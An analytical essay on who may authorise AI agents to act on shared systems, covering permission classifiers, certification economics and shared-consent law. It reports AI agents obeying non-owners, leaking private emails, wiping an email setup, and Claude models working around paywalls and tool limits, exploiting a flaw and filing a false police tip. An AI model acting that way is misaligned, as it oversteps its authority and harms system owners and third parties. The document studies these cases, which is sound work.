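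People do worse than auto mode's classifier when the danger is obvious. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one of the permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, the testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default, but the gap is too large for that interest to account for it.

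Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. More importantly for this section, both figures exclude harm that the user explicitly asked for, so a session in which a user told her agent to wipe a colleague's data and it obeyed would not have counted.

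### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent could at least refuse people who have no right to instruct it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and computers, and connected them to a chat server. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

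The agents carried out most of the requests they received from people who were not their owners. They ran commands, handed over files and generally balked only when a request looked harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but later disclosed the whole email that contained it. A third gave away its owner's private email address while declining to arrange a meeting with him.

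In one case, a researcher asked an agent she did not own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, then went ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the email program by hand, and the secret remained on the email provider's server. The agent had sought approval before a destructive action, as the developers' rules recommend, but from someone who had no right to give it. An agent that asks the contractor to confirm deleting her colleagues' branch does much the same.

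Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to measure how common they were. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, and most companies would be more careful. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as by refusing to help forge the sender of an email. But this test was easier than the contractor's case, because an agent only had to recognise that the person asking was not its owner.

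Developers have made more progress against instructions that outsiders hide in web pages and files, which can make an agent a confused deputy. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried such attacks 720 times against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. A model can learn never to treat text on a web page as an order, but no rule that simple works for its own user, because it is meant to carry out the user's orders and the user is usually entitled to give them.

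### Working around a restriction

Sometimes the system owner has clearly marked what is off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. One of these submissions was a tip about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

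Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. It considered the behaviour much less serious than its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which it had disclosed over the summer. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and the company notified each of them. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The people running these tests were entitled to use Claude, but they could not authorize it to enter other people's systems. Demanding a token or a fee is one of the clearest ways a website can signal to a visiting program that access is restricted, yet the models treated the demand as a technical problem to solve. An agent that works around a paywall may also work around a protected branch. Microsoft's proposed rule, that a model should fail the task rather than work around the rules, may therefore be useful beyond paywalls,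 provided that training can make models follow it.

The report is a collection of cases, so it can't show how often this happens. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a night. If the rate were one in 10,000 and the behaviour were spread evenly, an agent that produced 300 completions would have about a 3% chance of doing it at least once, and a company running a hundred of these agents could expect about three cases a night. The real rate may be well below one in 10,000, though monitoring can also miss cases.

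Some models act destructively less often than others. In a test described in the same notes, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent. Later models may do better still, but an agent that acts destructively in about a fifth of difficult cases is a poor final safeguard for a table of customer orders.

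### What an agent can and cannot see

A coding agent can find many signs of who has a stake in a system, such as whose commits are on a branch, when somebody last used it, and whether a file contains notice of a freeze. But it can't see the contractor's agreement with the retailer, or know that a manager told her over lunch to clear out the old branches. The signs can make her seem to have less authority than she does, or more. The other people with commits on a branch may all have agreed to delete it, and a branch containing only her work may belong entirely to the retailer, which paid for it.

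An agent can use other people's commits to inform a decision but can't treat them as approval, and the same is true of the documents that Zhou and Zhang describe. The commits give the agent a reason to ask, but it can't infer the answer from them.

People quickly become less attentive to permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. In its study with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing fifty or more requests. An agent that asks about everything therefore learns less from each successive answer. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than risk, but they suggest that people read the plans. An agent would probably learn more by mentioning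 the other developers' commits once, in its plan, than by requesting permission for each of forty commands.

Refusing also has drawbacks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either done that or told the program to stop asking about typed commands. Users whose agent keeps refusing can also switch to a competitor's, so every developer has a commercial reason to make its agent a little more obliging than a system owner would like.

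Stopping more of the actions that overstep means blocking many more harmless ones. If one checked action in a thousand oversteps, the error rates from Anthropic's staff sessions imply that, in 10,000 actions, the full check would stop about eight of the ten that overstep and block 40 harmless ones. The quick first stage, which leans towards blocking, would on its own stop about nine of the ten and block roughly 850 harmless actions. Few users would accept about 810 more interruptions to prevent one more mistake, especially if the mistake would affect somebody else.

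A system owner may see it differently, since the table or the branch is its own. But the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's caution. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should count the unauthorised effects an agent could still cause, as well as what it actually did. By that measure, an agent that declines to delete the branch still poses a risk, because its token can delete the branch and a later instruction or a bad guess may lead it to do so. If the retailer protects the branch, or requires a token that can't delete anything, the outcome no longer depends on whether the agent noticed the commits.

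Where the retailer hasn't done that, the agent's best move is often to ask someone other than its user. It could leave a comment for the two developers whose commits are on `checkout-redesign`, then keep working on the checkout fault and leave the branch alone until one of them replies. If they are asleep as well, the branch can wait, because deleting an old branch is rarely urgent.

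## Whose permission should govern

Asking the two developers about `checkout-redesign` makes sense only if their answer counts. Three parties could claim the right to decide. The contractor wants the branch deleted, the retailer owns the repository, and the developers have spent a month on the code.

### The user's claim

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, published in July 2026, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to use it through an agent, and that whoever wants to block the agent should have to justify doing so. On this view, the agent is only a means of using a right that its user already has. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient too ill to make them, since a hospital that ignores the relative is overriding the patient.

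Services often forbid customers to share their access with other people. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents are different because a friend who borrows a subscription might otherwise have paid for one, while an agent would never have been a customer, so the service loses no sale.

This argument is convincing when what is at stake belongs to the user. If a man may read his own pension statement, the pension company needs a good reason to stop an agent from explaining it to him. The hospital case is similar because the decision concerns the patient's own body.

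The argument weakens when someone gave the user access because they trusted her judgement. Suppose the retailer employs a refunds officer to decide which claims look fraudulent. If it forbids her to lend her login, it does so because it wants the person it chose to make those decisions, not because it fears losing a sale. Unlike a browser, an agent that approves claims overnight replaces her judgement with its own.

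She could reply that the retailer also hired her to choose her tools, and that nobody asks permission to use a spreadsheet formula. That is a good reply as long as she still decides which claims to pay. The retailer gets what it hired her for if the agent sorts the claims and she reads each one before paying it, but not if she goes home and lets the agent pay them.

The user's claim is also weaker when the agent's actions affect other people. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, started editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Almost anyone may edit Wikipedia, so its user was almost certainly entitled to do so. But volunteers have to review the edits, and hundreds of such agents could take up all their time. The volunteers soon spotted this one, and Wikipedia banned it.

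Pattison and colleagues accept that ban. They would let a service restrict agents to prevent a concrete risk, such as server overload, fraud or a breach of other people's privacy, if the restriction is likely to work, no milder measure would do, and it does no more harm than good. Evidence of the risk can come from safety tests as well as past incidents, but speculation is not enough. In return, agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them.

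The disagreement with system owners is about who has to prove their case. Putting the burden on a shop with millions of customers is reasonable, because a single customer can't negotiate with it. It is harder to see why the retailer should need evidence to keep an agent out of its own orders table, since the analyst has no personal stake in it. The error rates Anthropic has published for its own permission check would probably be enough evidence, but a small firm shouldn't have to look for them.

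Pattison and colleagues think their principle extends to the business records companies keep in online software, where many suppliers have recently begun to block agents. There, though, the entitled customer is usually a company. If the retailer rents its accounting software, it can object when the supplier stops its agents from reading its own accounts. The analyst can't use that argument against the retailer, because the accounts belong to the retailer.

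### The owner's veto

An owner can see things that no single user can. The analyst sees some duplicate orders, but the retailer knows that the warehouse reads the same table at two in the morning, that the auditors want the original rows, and that six other analysts have had the same idea. Load is also a concern, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate twenty times the traffic of a person. If the table disappears, the retailer has to restore it and explain the loss to its customers.

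The owner doesn't bear the whole loss, however. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's car rental customers spent the weekend reconstructing their bookings. An owner that decides alone may therefore take risks that its customers would have refused.

Owners can also profit from a veto. A shopping site that sells its own agent can block everyone else's and give security as the reason. A software company can block agents that would help customers move their records to a competitor. Pattison and colleagues concede that US competition law won't do much about this, because it imposes no general duty to help a rival, so they want new legislation. They also point out that websites have never fully controlled how people use them, since the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers. That is a fair answer to an owner who objects to an agent reading a page, but a weaker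 one when the agent can place orders or delete things.

An outsider can often tell a genuine safety rule from a pretext by checking whether the owner applies the rule to its own agent and whether it first tried something narrower, such as limiting the number of requests. Most employers look fairly innocent by those tests. The retailer gains no advantage over a rival by keeping its analysts' agents from deleting orders, so its veto is less suspect than Amazon's veto over Perplexity.

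But an employer's systems also hold records that belong to its staff. If the analyst wants an agent to check her own payslips for mistakes, the retailer is in much the same position as the pension company, and it should have to give a reason for refusing. Whose permission should govern can therefore differ between two records in one system, even though the same login opens both.

### Permission on conditions

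Zhang and Xu propose taking away the platform's veto only when an agent meets a safety standard. They examine the idea with an economic model that has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each party first makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship:

- The user designs workflows, specifies her preferences and monitors the agent.
- The provider adapts the agent to the platform and makes it reliable and compliant.
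- The platform builds its infrastructure, login checks and fraud prevention.

Only afterwards do they bargain over the benefits. The model divides these by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what its arrival adds, taken over every order in which the three could come together. For the provider this works out as:

provider's share = (2G + UA + AP − 2UP) ÷ 6

G is the benefit when the user, the agent provider and the platform all cooperate, minus the expected harm. UA is what the user and the agent provider could achieve without the platform. AP is the equivalent amount for the agent provider and the platform without the user, and UP is the equivalent for the user and the platform without the agent provider.

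UA is zero under platform control, because the platform can block the agent, and positive under user control, because the user can keep running the agent in her browser without the platform's cooperation. Each extra pound of UA adds about 17p each to the provider's and user's shares and takes 33p from the platform's. A platform with a veto can therefore keep more of what the user and provider's work produces. They expect this and invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. For example, an analyst who has spent three weeks teaching an agent a supplier's product codes has little bargaining power when the supplier starts charging for agent access.

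User control reduces hold-up but leaves some risks uncovered. In the model, expected harm falls as the provider invests more:

K = ρ₀ ÷ (1 + ρ₁i)

Here i is the provider's investment, ρ₀ is the expected harm if it invests nothing, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces harm. The provider pays the whole cost of its investment but receives only a third of the benefit from any reduction in harm, because harm enters its share through G, which has a weight of two sixths. It therefore invests too little in safety.

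Certification sets a maximum acceptable harm, K̄. If an agent's K is no higher than K̄, the platform may not refuse it merely for being automated. If K is higher, the platform keeps its veto. Zhang and Xu set ρ₀ at 0.15 and ρ₁ at 2, and find that welfare (the benefits minus the harm and the cost of the investments) is highest when K̄ is 0.0305. To qualify, the provider must invest (0.15 ÷ 0.0305 − 1) ÷ 2, or 1.96. The table compares the results.

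| Rule | Provider's investment | Expected harm | Welfare | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.89 | 0.020 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 0.043 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 0.041 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certification | 1.96 | 0.020 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the values in these simulations to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from any real platform.

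The figures also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Expected harm is slightly lower under user control than under platform control, contrary to platforms' warnings. This is because the provider receives a third of the benefit of safety under either rule, and invests a little more when nobody can hold it up for better terms. The platform's ability to switch off a dangerous agent, its best practical argument for control, has little effect on this result. Platform control does better than user control in about 46% of the cases in a separate exercise, but there Zhang and Xu more than tripled the baseline risk and assumed that only 15% of the provider's investment went into security.

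Certification raises welfare by 1.08 compared with platform control, but only 0.023 of that comes from lower expected harm. Nearly all the gain comes from a more capable agent. The model uses a single number for the provider's investment in safety and in usefulness, so a rule that requires a safer agent also produces a more useful one. In practice, a provider could spend heavily on audit logs without making its agent any better at finding duplicates. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the single number combines the two, and that a provider might need a subsidy or another incentive to meet the best standard.

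Platform control reduced the provider's investment in all 14 variations of the model tested, and certification beat both alternatives in 13. The paper still contains a reminder to check its list of variations against the code "before submission", so the count deserves limited weight. The hold-up argument follows from the formula for the shares, so it doesn't depend on the count.

The case for certification as a safety measure depends on what the certificate requires. Zhang and Xu suggest that an agent should act only with its user's explicit authorisation, stop when the user withdraws it, keep reliable logs and take no more data than the task needs. They also suggest that the agent's provider should accept responsibility when it goes beyond its task. An agent certified to compare products would need separate certification to pay for them. Platforms know their own systems best, but if they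 ran the certification, they could design the test to keep rivals out. A government office may be too slow. Where a platform competes with agent providers, Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight.

None of this establishes that the user had the right to delegate. A roadworthiness certificate shows a car is safe to drive, but not that the driver had permission to borrow it. If the analyst may not let anything else touch the orders table, she may not let a certified agent do so either.

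The retailer can still use the idea without waiting for a regulator. It could publish a list of the agents its analysts may use, the jobs each agent may do, and the jobs that need supervision. This would give the analyst the permission she lacks, on the retailer's terms. It would also deal with hold-up inside the company, because before she spent three weeks on a workflow, she would know that the IT department wasn't about to ban it.

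### Five people with equal rights

So far there has been one owner to ask. Suppose instead that five team leaders have an equal say over the orders table, and one of them wants to let an agent update it. The group could require approval from any one leader, a majority, or all five.

Let p be the chance that each leader approves, and suppose that they judge independently. The chance that the agent gets access is then:

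- any one: 1 − (1 − p)⁵
- majority: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
- all: p⁵

Suppose each leader mistakenly approves a harmful grant of access with probability 0.2 and approves a useful one with probability 0.9. The three terms for the majority rule are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals.

| Rule | Harmful grant passes | Useful grant passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.67 | 1.00 |
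| Majority | 0.058 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.0003 | 0.59 |

Each of the five leaders is right at least four times in five, yet two thirds of the harmful grants get through under the first rule, which lets any one leader grant access. Most software applies that rule without anyone having chosen it, because each leader has a login and can use it to connect an agent. With ten leaders instead of five, the probability that a harmful grant passes rises to 0.89.

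Requiring everyone's approval almost eliminates harmful grants, but it also blocks two in five useful ones. If ten of a hundred requests are harmful, unanimity stops about 0.6 more harmful grants than a majority vote would and blocks about 36 additional useful ones. It is worthwhile only if one harmful grant does more than about 63 times as much harm as a useful one does good. That could be true of permission to delete every customer's bookings, but not of permission to fix the spelling of street names.

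Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Although nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, four people are enough for about an even chance that somebody takes it. The team leaders' probability of 0.2 corresponds to a slightly less harmful action, 0.84 standard deviations below zero.

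Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he stays dead. The five team leaders likewise lose 41% of their useful grants under the unanimity rule, because a single refusal blocks a grant.

People can reduce this problem by sharing what they know or letting the group decide. In the five-person version of the model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. A person who can't consult the others can instead require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each person should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 standard deviations when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. A team leader can do something similar without mathematics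 by asking herself, before connecting an agent to the orders table, why none of the other four has done it.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, an awkward case for their view. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sides with the critics. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse is not a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent, since people who know they are fallible can allow for it.

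Bostrom and his co-authors reply that acting alone may have done good in the past because other pressures, such as deference to authority, held people back too much. A user who can connect an agent with one click faces little pressure of that kind. And a team leader who finds evidence of fraud in the orders table can copy it herself without giving an agent free access to the table overnight.

These figures hold only if the five leaders judge independently. If four of them always copy the head of sales, a harmful grant passes with probability 0.2 and a useful one with probability 0.9 under every rule. Suppose instead that they copy one person's judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. A harmful grant then passes with probability 0.44 if any one leader can approve it, 0.13 by majority and 0.10 by unanimity. Correlation therefore makes the first rule safer and the other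 two more dangerous. The increase in risk is largest under unanimity, where the probability of passing a harmful grant rises from about one in 3,000 to one in ten.

Five signatures can therefore mean much less than they appear to, especially if all five people relied on the agent provider's sales page or asked the same chatbot. The leaders should share the facts, but each should record an answer before seeing the others'.

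A majority can also outvote the person with the most to lose. If the finance team needs the duplicate rows for a tax audit, it still needs them after four people from other teams approve deleting them. Where the co-holders can divide a system, each should decide about the part that only their team relies on, and they should vote on the rest.

### What shared homes suggest

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in shared homes. The police normally need a warrant to search a house, but they can search without one if somebody with authority over it consents, so the courts had to decide whose consent is enough.

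In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a suspected bank robber in the yard of the house where he lived, left him in a squad car, and asked a woman who shared his bedroom for permission to search. She agreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that consent from someone with "common authority" over a place is valid against an absent person who shares it. That authority comes from shared use of the place, not ownership. People who share a home accept the risk that one of them will let somebody in. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), the Court added that a search can be lawful even if the police wrongly but reasonably believed that the person who let them in shared the home.

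In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), both occupants were at home. Janet Randolph told the police that her husband Scott used cocaine. He refused to let them search the house, so they asked her. She agreed and led an officer to a bedroom, where he found a drinking straw with powder on it. The Court held, by five votes to three, that Scott's refusal overrode her consent. Justice David Souter reasoned that no sensible visitor would walk in on one tenant's invitation while another stood at the door saying "stay out".

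These are constitutional limits on the police, so they don't bind an employer or an agent. They are useful here because the judges were trying to describe how people who share something ordinarily treat each other. Souter also gave examples of access without authority. Hotel staff can enter a guest's room to clean it but can't admit the police, and a landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's home. Similarly, an administrator or a support technician may be able to open every table in the retailer's database without being entitled to let an agent in.

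Consent can also cover one part of a home and not another. The Court quoted a legal treatise's suggestion that a child of eight might be able to let a caller into the hall, and added that nobody would expect the child to authorise a search of the parents' bedroom. One team leader might reasonably let an agent read the orders table without asking the other four. Deleting the table is different. People who share a house accept that they will sometimes meet guests they dislike, but they haven't agreed to let a guest demolish the kitchen, and sharing a table is likewise a poor basis for letting one leader consent to its deletion.

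The rule in *Randolph* protects only occupants who are present to object, so it doesn't cover someone held in a squad car outside or asleep in the next room. Chief Justice John Roberts complained in dissent that this makes protection a matter of luck, and he suggested that a guest might well go in if two out of three occupants said yes. The majority admitted that the line was formal but didn't want to make the police track down everyone who might object. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the objector must be present.

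Even that protection may not extend to computers. In *US v. King* (2010), available on FindLaw, a federal appeals court upheld the seizure of a computer that a man shared with a woman, because he had put his own hard drive in it without a password and so accepted the risk that she would consent to the seizure. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, notes that the court limited *Randolph* to homes and expressly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit.

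A rule that depends on who is present would work badly for unattended agents. At two in the morning the other four team leaders are asleep, so whoever started the agent would always get their way. The Court ignored absent people because they were hard to find, but a database can message four people in a second. It can also keep a refusal on file, so there is no good reason for an objection to lapse when the person who made it logs off.

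The leaders could adapt the *Randolph* rule so that any one of them may approve an agent unless another objects. If each leader who would object has only a 50% chance of noticing the request in time, a harmful grant passes with probability 0.07 and a useful one with probability 0.77. The majority rule did better in the table, but only because all five leaders voted. If each votes only half the time and a grant still needs three approvals, a useful one passes with probability 0.41.

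Busy people are better off with the right to object when the agent's work is routine and somebody can undo it. But the agent should need explicit approvals to delete a table, because the table should stay if nobody answers the request.

### People who hold no access

The customers in the orders table have no login, and neither did the rental firms' customers who arrived to collect their cars, so a vote among people with access leaves them out. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which three people can each take an action and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions it will affect are opposed. They also note that a vote among those able to act can exclude people who gave up the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. For example, a team leader who gave up her deletion rights because they frightened her would lose her vote on deletion, leaving the decision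 to colleagues who were comfortable keeping theirs.

Giving everyone affected a veto would be unworkable, though. If the table held a thousand customers, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to any given change, about 63% of changes would be vetoed. A vote would be little better, because most customers would know nothing about the job and wouldn't want to learn, and removing a duplicate order makes almost no difference to any of them.

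The retailer owes all its customers protection, whether or not they hear about the agent. It should keep a backup that the agent can't reach, give the agent only the customer data the job requires, and stop it from sending customers' addresses elsewhere. The customers left the choice of tools to the retailer when they bought their lamps, but they relied on it to take ordinary care. Under Zhang and Xu's scheme, a certified agent would lose its right of access if it exposed other people's data outside its authorised task.

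Notice is worth giving when the people who receive it can act on it. If PocketOS had told the rental firms that a coding agent could reach its systems, they could have kept their own copies of the coming week's bookings or found another supplier. Hardly anyone would read a sentence about agents in the retailer's privacy policy, so it would help customers far less, and it couldn't replace the backup.

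Messages are a harder case. Zhang and Xu use a dispute between WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and an assistant called Doubao to show why social apps differ from shops. An agent that summarises a group chat reads what everyone wrote, although only one member chose to use it. The others sent her their messages, so she may read them, and she may probably use software to help. But they didn't choose to send them to the company that runs the software. A visible sign that an agent is reading the chat would be easy to add and would let the other members decide what to write. If the chat is a patient support group, whose members joined on the understanding that only other patients would read their posts, a sign is not enough and the group should decide whether to allow the agent.

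People have the strongest claim to a say when there are few of them, they are easy to find, and they could lose something that nobody can easily replace. The rental firms could have negotiated a say in their contracts, such as a clause keeping unattended agents away from live bookings. The two developers on `checkout-redesign` shouldn't need a clause, because their names are on the commits and the contractor can reach them with one message. They can't forbid the deletion, since the branch belongs to the retailer, which may decide to scrap their work. But the retailer should hear from them first, and the contractor shouldn't make that decision on the retailer's behalf.
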